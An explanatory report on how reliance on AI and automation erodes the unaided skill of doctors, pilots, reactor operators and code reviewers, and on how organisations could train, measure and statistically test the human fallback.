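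The content of the sessions may matter more than their number. A doctor who misses an adenoma on an AI-free day usually gets no feedback on the miss. A hospital could instead have doctors search recorded colonoscopies with the AI's marks hidden, then reveal the marks and an expert's findings. This would resemble the planted threats in airport security and pose no risk to patients. Nobody appears to have tested whether it preserves doctors' ability to detect adenomas in real procedures.

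Another proposal is to have people attempt a case before seeing the AI's answer. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, applies this to physics students who use AI to write simulations. Students must predict the size, sign and units of the result before running anything. A student who expected a ball to land after two seconds has a reason to question a plot in which it lands after twenty. Engelhardt also sets coding quizzes without AI, asks students to find planted errors, and has them explain their AI-assisted programs aloud. He acknowledges that his field has no controlled studies of students who learn this way.

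In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several designs meant to make people think before accepting AI advice, including one that had them commit to an answer first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs together reduced how often people followed wrong recommendations, compared with showing only the recommendation and an explanation. People also liked them less, so staff might look for ways around them. The experiment measured decisions made with the AI available. It didn't test whether people could still do the task unaided after months of working this way.

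The method is also hard to apply to some tasks. A radiologist can mark a still image before seeing the AI's marks, but a doctor withdrawing the camera during a colonoscopy has to react as the bowel moves past. Delaying the AI's box around a polyp by a second or two would give the doctor a chance to see the polyp first, but the polyp might leave the screen before the box appears. The method is easier to apply to code review, because a programmer can list the suspected faults before opening the AI's report, and a manager can compare the two lists over time.

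*Rotation* means moving people between work with AI and work without it. The colonoscopy studies used different versions of rotation but did not set out to test them. The Polish centres alternated by day, and the Norwegian doctors worked for months with AI and then months without. Detection fell under the daily arrangement and stayed about the same after the longer one, but the countries, doctors, patients and measures differed too much to conclude that long rotations are better. Whichever version works best, rotation also produces regular records of unaided performance, which a hospital that leaves the AI on all the time does not have.

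### Assistance that leaves room to learn

Some researchers have tried to build AI help that protects learning while people use it, as an alternative to periods of practice without AI. One early method, from *Fake it till you make it* (Bragg and Brunskill, 2020), lets learners make small mistakes but usually prevents large ones.

The software estimates the total reward a learner can expect after each possible action, assuming that everything afterwards goes as well as possible. Researchers write this estimate as Q. The cost of a mistake is the difference between the best action and the one the learner chose:

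ΔQ = Q(best action) − Q(learner's action)

If ΔQ is below a threshold, the software allows the learner's action. Above it, the software may substitute the best action, and is more likely to do so the more serious the mistake. A learner who turned into a parking space slightly too late would end up parked crooked, but the software would probably stop the car if the learner were about to hit a wall. The method depends on good estimates of Q, which are hard to obtain for most real tasks. Bragg and Brunskill also designed it around simulated learners that update their behaviour in a particular way.

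*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need a model of how the learner learns. It builds on *shared control*, in which the software blends its steering with the person's. With a blend of α = 0.8, the software supplies 80 percent of the control. This keeps the car on the road, but drivers may not realise how little they contributed to the result.

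The method first estimates how much a person could learn in each situation, such as a particular position and speed on a racetrack. It compares how well people do from that point with and without help:

learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

The software then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, written φ. φ is highest where help makes a large difference. It is low on an easy straight, where drivers do well with or without help, and in situations so difficult that they fail even with help. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks they can manage with assistance but not yet alone.

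Next, the software considers several possible routes and gives each a score:

score = w₁ × (average φ along the route) + w₂ × (reward for the task)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between learning and immediate performance, and the researchers usually made them equal. Suppose one route has an average φ of 0.7 and a reward of 0.5, while another has 0.3 and 0.8. With both weights at 0.5, the first scores 0.60 and the second 0.55, so the software guides the driver along the first even though it is slower. After one step along that route, the software plans again.

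Finally, the help tapers where learning is most likely:

α′ = α × (1 − φ)

If α is 0.8, the software supplies 60 percent of the control where φ is 0.25 but only 20 percent where φ is 0.75. The driver therefore does most of the steering where there is most to learn, and can see the effect of their actions. A workload trigger does nearly the opposite, giving the software control when the work becomes hard.

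The weak point is the definition of learnability, which measures the benefit of help rather than the benefit of practice. A strong autopilot may get a beginner through a corner that the beginner could not learn in an hour. The gap between assisted and unassisted performance would be large there, so the software would send the beginner to that corner and then reduce its help. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether φ picks out the right situations.

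### What the driving experiments found

Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on simulated learners landing a spacecraft in a simple computer game. These learners became better at landing unaided than those trained with Bragg and Brunskill's method, with ordinary shared control or without help. The researchers then recruited 60 people, mostly university students, for two driving-simulator experiments. Each experiment divided 30 participants evenly between the new method, ordinary shared control and practice without help.

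In the racing experiment, participants drove two laps unaided, practised for two laps, and then drove two more unaided. Those who practised with the new method cut their lap times about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary shared control. They also had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone. Solo practice improved lap times the most, but the new method did better on smoothness and on how closely drivers followed an expert's line.

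The parking experiment produced the largest difference. Participants made two unaided attempts, practised four times and then parked unaided from both a familiar and an unfamiliar starting angle. From the unfamiliar angle, those who had practised with the new method improved more than seven times as much as those who had practised with ordinary shared control. From the familiar angle, most differences were too small to be statistically reliable. During practice, people using the new method again had fewer collisions than those practising alone, but people using ordinary shared control had the fewest.

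A ratio like seven to one can mislead, because if people gain almost nothing from ordinary shared control, even a modest gain from another method is many times larger. With only ten people per method, the ratio is also very uncertain. The comparison still supports the main idea that software can keep learners fairly safe while leaving them enough of the work to learn from.

The experiments also tested a simpler system than the full method. The researchers estimated learnability beforehand from other novices and did not update it as each participant improved. In the parking task, they treated every route as equally good for performance, so the software chose the starting point based only on learnability. It remains open whether a system could track a person's changing skill quickly enough to adjust its help during real work.

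The researchers present their method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, but their participants were learners who took an unaided test within about an hour of starting, so the results are about acquiring a skill. The experiments did not include experienced operators who had gone months without practice, and the researchers list longer retention studies as future work. Testing whether the method prevents skill loss would require skilled drivers or pilots to use either the method or ordinary assistance for several months and then perform the task alone.

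Parts of the method would also be hard to use in real operations. A simulator can send a student wide into a corner to help them learn, but an airline could not choose a more difficult landing approach with passengers aboard. Gradually reducing the help is more practical, since the software would only do less in situations that arise anyway, and could take over again if the operator's error grew. Srivastava and colleagues suggest applying the method to programming, where the software could offer a single word, a line or a whole function. A programmer might get one line at a time while learning a library, and whole functions for code they already know well.

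### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop AI systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

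These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, including many medical devices.

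Neither article sets a practice schedule like the one for American reactor operators. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify their competence for periods when the AI is unavailable. A regulator could argue that an overseer whose skill has faded no longer has the "necessary competence" required by Article 26, but each organisation would have to find its own way to detect the decline.

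Knowing about over-reliance is also only a modest safeguard. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy. Awareness helps even less when the AI misses something. If polyp-detecting software fails to mark an adenoma, the doctor has no output to question or override, and the patient depends on the doctor's ability to find it unaided.

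Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. An organisation that did so would have evidence about its overseers' competence before the duties take effect. It would need enough unaided cases to judge each person, which is difficult even in a busy clinic. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 percent of patients on average could easily find them in about 19 to 37 percent over 100 colonoscopies by chance, so a fall of six points would not be clear evidence of lost skill.

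## What a safety claim about human takeover needs

An organisation that relies on a fallback operator needs a safety claim specific enough that a test could disprove it. For example, an airline might claim that if every airspeed display fails in cruise, any pilot on its roster will recognise the fault and stabilise the aircraft within 30 seconds, at least 99 times in 100, even on the day before that pilot's next simulator session. A claim such as "our pilots are trained to take over" is too vague to test in this way.

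The airline has to name the failure because people can handle one fault well and another badly. In tests by Casner and colleagues, for example, pilots noticed a lagging altimeter much more readily than a false airspeed reading. The airline also has to set a time limit because the right action can come too late.

The claim has to hold at the worst point of the practice cycle and for the weakest qualified pilot. Skill is lowest just before a practice session, and a failure can happen then as easily as the day after the session. Ebbatson found that pilots can pass a licence check and still be weak at handling the aircraft, and passengers can't choose which pilot is on duty.

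### How reliability analysts credit training

The nuclear industry already puts numbers on operators' failures. Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will fail at a task, so that engineers can include it in a plant's overall risk calculation alongside the pumps and valves. SPAR-H, a simple method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts with a failure probability of 1 percent for a diagnosis and 0.1 percent for an action. The analyst then applies a multiplier for each of eight conditions, including stress, written procedures and training:

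P(failure) = starting probability × multiplier₁ × … × multiplier₈

*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) gives these values for experience and training. The percentages assume that all other conditions are normal.

| Experience and training | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | × 10, giving 10% | × 3, giving 0.3% |
| Nominal | × 1, giving 1% | × 1, giving 0.1% |
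| High | × 0.5, giving 0.5% | × 0.5, giving 0.05% |

If a takeover requires both a diagnosis and an action, the crew's estimated chance of failing is about 1.1 percent with nominal training and 10.3 percent with low training. An analyst who rates the crew's training as low instead of nominal therefore raises the estimate more than ninefold.

There is little evidence for such a large difference. SPAR-H takes many of its values from an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). In THERP, high stress multiplies a skilled operator's error rate by up to 5 and a novice's by up to 10, so a novice under the same stress makes errors about twice as often. The first version of SPAR-H, in 1995, had a multiplier of 10 for inexperienced and poorly trained crews, which seems to be THERP's figure for a novice under stress. The developers later used expert judgement to lower the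 multiplier for actions to 3, but kept 10 for diagnosis.

SPAR-H may count stress twice, because THERP's figure of ten for a novice already includes stress and SPAR-H has a separate multiplier of 5 for extreme stress. An analyst who rates a crew as poorly trained and extremely stressed multiplies its estimated chance of an action error by 15 and of a wrong diagnosis by 50. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the conditions may not multiply this way or act independently, and that the method does not guarantee valid estimates.

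For a fallback operator, a bigger problem is that the three levels don't adjust for the time since the last practice. A crew rated nominal gets the same credit the day after a simulator session as the day before the next one. An analyst who thinks the crew has become rusty can only move it to the low level, which multiplies the estimated error probability for a diagnosis by ten.

Swain and Guttmann (1980) gave practice some early attention in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft of the THERP handbook, which included a figure titled "Hypothetical Effects of Practice and No Practice on Maintenance of Emergency Skills". Because the effects are hypothetical, a plant can't use the figure to justify a particular practice interval. They considered their error probabilities adequate for judging the relative merits of different arrangements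 within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants", which are more modest uses than showing that a crew will succeed 99 times in 100.

### The NRC's newer method

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) divides a task into noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating with other teams. For each way the task can fail, the analyst starts from a base probability that depends on how familiar the situation is, how good the available information is and how complex the task is. The analyst then adjusts this probability using weights for other conditions. Training is one of the method's 20 conditions and has its own table of weights.

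These weights have a broader base than SPAR-H's multipliers. The NRC derived them from its database of human error, which draws on operating experience and on studies from inside and outside the nuclear industry. It sorted this material into 27 tables, 20 of them on the effects of individual conditions. But weights drawn from so many kinds of work can only suggest how a typical crew would perform. They don't measure how much of a particular skill one plant's operators retain after five months.

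IDHEAS-ECA calculates the probability of running out of time separately. As an invented example, suppose operators have 90 seconds to take over, and the time they need is normally distributed with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 20. They will be too late about 7 percent of the time. If lack of practice raises the mean to 75 seconds, they will be too late about 23 percent of the time, even if they still do everything correctly. A test that records only whether the operator did the right thing can therefore miss much of the decline.

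Different analysts can also get different answers from the same method. In a US study, nine teams of analysts predicted how reactor crews would perform in simulated emergencies. Several teams applied each method, so the NRC could separate the analysts' influence from the method's and identify which parts of a method people apply differently. Only four crews took part, so the study could reveal which tasks were hard but could not confirm a failure rate of 1 percent. Even if all four crews had succeeded at a task, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 53 percent.

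### The reserve that an outage requires

Gan and Gan instead propose that an organisation measure its people's ability and work out how much of it to keep in reserve. Their model covers people who review work for a specified kind of error, usually with an automated checker. It applies to recognised outages, when the organisation knows the checker is unavailable and asks its staff to continue without it.

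The model uses the sensitivity index, d′. When people combine independent sources of evidence, the squares of their d′ values add up:

d′² = B + K + G

B is what people without special training could detect, K is the capability that comes from training and practice, and G is what the checker adds. In one example, B is 0.25, K is 2.46 and G is 6.25, for a total of 8.96 and a d′ of about 3. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, reviewers then catch 91 percent of errors. Without the checker, the total drops to 2.71 and they catch 50 percent.

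An organisation can also work backwards from the detection rate it wants. To catch a share 1 − ε of errors with a false-alarm rate of α, reviewers need

required d′ = z(1 − α) + z(1 − ε)

Catching 90 percent with 5 percent false alarms requires a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. Squaring this and subtracting the baseline gives a required K of 8.31, more than three times what the organisation in the example has. If it could tolerate false alarms on 20 percent of sound cases during an outage, the required K would fall to 4.26.

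The reviewers also have to stay above that level until help arrives. Let K* be the required capability, q the share of capability that survives each period, and L the number of periods before newly started training begins to count. If no other training is already under way, the organisation needs a starting stock of at least

K ≥ q^−(L−1) × K*

Suppose reviewers need a capability of 1, keep 90 percent of their capability each month, and new training takes four months to add any. Reviewers who start at 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 before the training takes effect, so they miss the requirement for three months. To still be at 1 in the fourth month, they need to start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372.

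The necessary reserve grows quickly with the loss rate and the training time:

| Share surviving each period | Training counts after 4 periods | After 7 periods | After 13 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.17 × K* | 1.36 × K* | 1.85 × K* |
| 90% | 1.37 × K* | 1.88 × K* | 3.54 × K* |
| 85% | 1.63 × K* | 2.65 × K* | 7.03 × K* |

Promising to retrain people after the checker fails can't replace this reserve, because retraining doesn't help with the work they review before it is finished. The organisation may have options that a pilot who has just lost the autopilot does not. It could hold a smaller reserve if the outage ended sooner, if trainees were already due to qualify, or if reviewing by hand during the outage kept people in practice. It might also be able to postpone the work or use a second checker.

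The formula assumes that the evidence sources are independent. If the reviewers and their remaining tools rely on the same faulty reference material, adding their contributions overstates how many errors they will catch together.

### A practice interval, worked through

The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary practice schedule. Suppose practice every six months fully restores a reviewer's capability, which then falls by 10 percent a month. After t months, 0.9^t of it remains. The table assumes that a freshly practised reviewer catches 90 percent of errors unaided, with 5 percent false alarms and the baseline from Gan and Gan's example.

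| Months since practice | Capability remaining | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 87% |
| 2 | 81% | 84% |
| 3 | 73% | 81% |
| 4 | 66% | 77% |
| 5 | 59% | 73% |
| 6, just before practice | 53% | 70% |

Capability averages about 74 percent over the six months, and the reviewer catches about 80 percent of errors. But just before the next practice session, capability has fallen to 53 percent and the reviewer misses 30 percent of errors, three times as many as at the start. An organisation that reported the average would overstate its fallback capability for the second half of every cycle. One that tested people straight after practice would report 90 percent, which holds only briefly.

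An organisation that needs its reviewers to keep at least 80 percent of their fresh capability would have to schedule practice about every two months, since 0.9^2.1 is about 0.8. It could instead keep the six-month interval and train people to 1.88 times the required level, so that they still meet that level on the last day. This is one way to think about overlearning.

The worst case combines the practice interval with the training lag. Suppose the checker fails the day before a practice session, the outage cancels the session, and new training needs four months to take effect. The reviewer's capability then declines for nine months after the last practice session, so it must start at about 2.6 times the required level (1 / 0.9⁹).

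A loss of 10 percent a month is hypothetical but not unreasonable. In the journal version of Tatel's meta-analysis, people had lost half of their training gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months, or about 10 percent a month if the loss is proportional. But that figure describes test scores rather than d′², and results varied widely between tasks. Assuming that one session restores everything is also optimistic. In the trial by Taylor and colleagues, rehearsing an approach without some of the usual instruments had no detectable benefit two months later.

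### Why a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

The reserve costs money because practising reviewers are slower than the automation. Gan and Gan simulated how much practice and training an organisation would pay for to minimise the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. They compared three checkers that differed only in how much information they provided.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught 5 periods later | Caught 10 periods later |
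|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation catches nearly every error in normal operation, but fewer than a quarter when the checker first fails after working for a long time. People with no special training would catch 12.6 percent, so the organisation's experienced staff are not much better. The catch rate then improves because the organisation starts retraining at once, and in this simulation new training takes effect in the next period. If training took longer to have an effect, the poor performance would last longer.

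The organisation pays for fewer hours of practice as the checker improves, even though it foresees that skill will decline and bears the full loss from every missed error. Human skill helps both when the checker is working and when it is down, but a better checker leaves people fewer errors to catch while it is working, so each hour of practice brings less benefit.

Over a long run of working periods and outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the worst. But during outages alone, the organisation with the best checker misses more, at 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. An organisation can therefore have a good long-run average even though its fallback fails when people need it.

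A checker's average availability can mislead in the same way. The simulated checkers are down for 20 percent of periods. If outages occurred independently in each period, a checker would work for five periods at a time on average and then be down for just over one. Gan and Gan instead made outages persistent, with working spells averaging about 33 periods and outages about eight. Both patterns give 80 percent availability, but under the second, people have much longer to get out of practice and then have to fill in for longer.

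Preventing the decline added fairly little to total costs in the simulation. Gan and Gan added a rule that people must always be able to catch at least half of the errors during an outage. The rule added nothing to total costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 percent with the strongest. Organisations with the strongest checker still had the lowest costs.

These figures come from a model with invented parameters, so they don't predict what a hospital or software company would do. The result depends on a better checker reducing the value of human skill. In the model, this holds whenever the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 percent, but at stricter limits it can fail if the checker is weak. A tool that makes expert interpretation more valuable could instead give the organisation a reason to invest more in its people.

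### Who gets the practice

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) examines which workers' skills a profit-seeking firm would maintain through practice. In its two-period model, AI outperforms the workers when it functions but sometimes fails. Giving people more of the work lowers output now but builds skill for later. The paper distinguishes the AI's capability (how good its output is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions).

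If workers can't change jobs, the firm gives the most hands-on work to the least skilled, because they have the most to gain and are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. This allocation suits a safety claim, which depends on the weakest qualified operator.

The pattern can reverse when workers are free to leave and firms can't compete on pay. A firm then attracts people by offering jobs that build valuable skills, which matters most to workers who are already fairly skilled. The firm may give those workers most of the practice, while its weakest operators get less but stay on the roster. A firm can also let a competitor do the training and hire from the same pool of workers. If workers respond only weakly to the chance to learn, firms invest less in skill than they would if nobody could leave.

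The firm neglects skill for different reasons in the two models. When workers can't leave, the firm in Singh and colleagues' model values human skill only as a fallback, so it has less reason to invest in skill if the AI fails less often. However, people may learn most from practice when the AI fails occasionally, so greater reliability can raise or lower the amount of practice. In Gan and Gan's model, people also contribute while the checker works, so the firm can cut practice because the checker has become more accurate, even if the checker fails just as often.

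Neither model estimates how a real firm behaves, but their results suggest that a regulator shouldn't expect self-interest to lead a firm to keep the required reserve, particularly if others bear the harm from its errors. When Gan and Gan assumed that an organisation with the intermediate checker bore only 30 percent of the harm, it kept less than a quarter as much capability and caught 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent when the checker failed.

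Gan and Gan suggest adapting the rules for reactor operators to this kind of work. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take regular tests without the checker, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The regulator or employer would base that minimum on the detection rate it needed, instead of choosing a number of hours. This would answer the FAA's objection to quotas without evidence only after someone had collected the evidence.

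### Measuring the reserve with planted errors

Natural errors are often too rare for anyone to measure how well people find them. Gan and Gan therefore propose planting known errors in work that experts have otherwise verified. A software company might insert a particular kind of security flaw into some code changes, then have its engineers review all the changes without the automated checker. It would count both misses and false alarms to calculate d′.

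The test cases should resemble the work people would face in an outage. If the checker is likely to fail when the code becomes unfamiliar, a test on familiar code will be too easy. The results also apply only to the kinds of error the company planted, since a reviewer who finds missing access checks may still overlook a timing fault.

The company can repeat the test with the checker available. In the model, reviewers' combined d′² should equal their unaided d′² plus the checker's. If the combined value is lower, reviewers may be deferring to the checker or duplicating what it already finds. The company can estimate the survival rate q by testing the same people again after a gap and recording their practice and training in between. It can estimate L from records of how long trainees take to become competent.

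These tests have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error in the example above is about 0.25 for d′ and about 0.8 for d′². That is precise enough to distinguish the company's current d′² of 2.71 from the 8.56 it needs to catch 90 percent of errors, but far too imprecise to detect the loss from one period without practice, which is 0.37 in the simulation. Detecting a loss that small would take roughly 3,600 cases of each kind in each test. If the company waited six periods, the loss would be about 1.5, which it could detect with around 200 of each. It could also pool results from several people, but it would then learn less about the weakest one.

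The method measures detection but not speed. For an airline or a reactor, finding the fault is only the first part of a takeover, so examiners would also have to time the response and check whether the operator controlled the system properly.

### How many successful takeovers are enough?

Suppose every takeover in a test succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5 percent:

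(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Thirty successful takeovers in a row show only that operators fail less than about 10 percent of the time. Showing that they fail less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 successes in a row, or about 470 trials if one takeover fails. Operators who meet that standard can still fail the test by bad luck. If their true failure rate is 0.5 percent, half of what the claim allows, they have only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure.

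The trials have to be independent, so 30 pilots can't each repeat the same fault ten times. After the first attempt they know the answer, and each attempt is also practice. If an airline tests pilots at the end of each six-month cycle, it gets at most two useful trials a year from each pilot, so it would need at least 150 pilots to complete 300 trials in a year. It would also have to delay any refresher until after the test and vary the details enough that pilots couldn't warn each other.

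Even then, 300 successes would support a claim only about the average pilot. If nine pilots in ten never failed and the tenth failed one time in ten, the average failure rate would be 1 percent, but the claim would be badly wrong for the tenth pilot. The airline can't test that pilot 300 times at the end of a practice cycle, because 300 cycles would take 150 years. It could look for weak pilots by measuring performance in more detail, such as how long they take to notice the fault or how far they stray from the flight path, and give them extra practice. That would support the claim indirectly, provided the measure predicts failures in real takeovers.

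### Why announced drills don't count

Airlines and power plants already run thousands of drills, and it is tempting to count them as trials. But a takeover succeeds only if the operator notices the failure, identifies it and acts correctly in time:

P(success) = P(notices) × P(identifies, having noticed) × P(acts in time, having identified)

An announced drill makes the first probability nearly 1, because the operator is expecting a fault. It does the same for the second if trainees can guess which fault is coming. Suppose an operator notices 90 percent of real failures in time and has a 99 percent chance of success at each of the other two steps. The operator would succeed in about 98 percent of drills where they know a fault is coming but not which one, and in about 88 percent of real failures. Running 10,000 of these drills would give a very precise estimate of the 98 percent, but it would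 not show how much lower the success rate is in real failures.

Pilots who know the date of a drill can also study beforehand. Announced drills are still useful for training, and failures in them are informative because someone who can't handle an expected fault is unlikely to do better when surprised.

To get valid trials, an airline could wait until the end of pilots' practice cycle and then add a fault to a simulator session they believed was about something else. The pilots would still know they were in a simulator, where faults are common. Reviewing written work or images is easier to test realistically, because an employer can mix planted errors into the ordinary workload and remove them before they do any harm.

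### How existing studies compare

Most of the experiments on pilots and process operators could not have supported a claim of a 1 percent failure rate, even if every participant had succeeded. The table shows the highest failure rate consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with everyone in a group succeeding once.

| Study | Group size | Failure rate still possible after a perfect score | What the study tested |
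|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | 16 pilots | 17% | Instrument faults, with no controlled gap since practice |
| Frank and Kluge | About 20 students | 14% | A requested plant start-up, one or two weeks after a refresher |
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 pilots | 12% | Multitasking while the automation was helping |
| Taylor and colleagues | 26 or 27 pilots | 11% | A scheduled check, two months after the last practice session |
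| Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues | 27 long-haul captains | 11% | Accuracy on an approach after the autopilot failed |

None of these researchers set out to support a safety claim, and small groups are often enough to compare two kinds of training. But none of the refresher trials tested an unexpected failure months after the last practice, and none of the adaptive-automation studies in Johnson's review measured long-term retention. The hand-back experiments used failures that people had to notice for themselves, but only within a single session.

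The colonoscopy studies have hundreds of unaided cases, but the researchers didn't know how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. The adenoma detection rate therefore isn't a hit rate, and nobody can calculate d′ from it. Testing doctors on recorded procedures that experts had already searched would solve this problem.

Routine records don't provide the missing evidence either. The 2016 audit found that the FAA could not say how often airline pilots flew by hand, so nobody could relate pilots' manual practice to their performance across the industry.

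An organisation that can't run 300 trials can still make a weaker claim. If its operators succeed in all 29 unannounced trials at the end of the practice cycle, it could claim a failure rate below 10 percent, averaged across its operators. If the automation drops out once in 10,000 hours, the engineers would have to plan for one accident in 100,000 hours. If that is too many, making the automation fail less often, or in a way that gives the operator more time, would be safer than assuming a takeover rate that nobody has measured.
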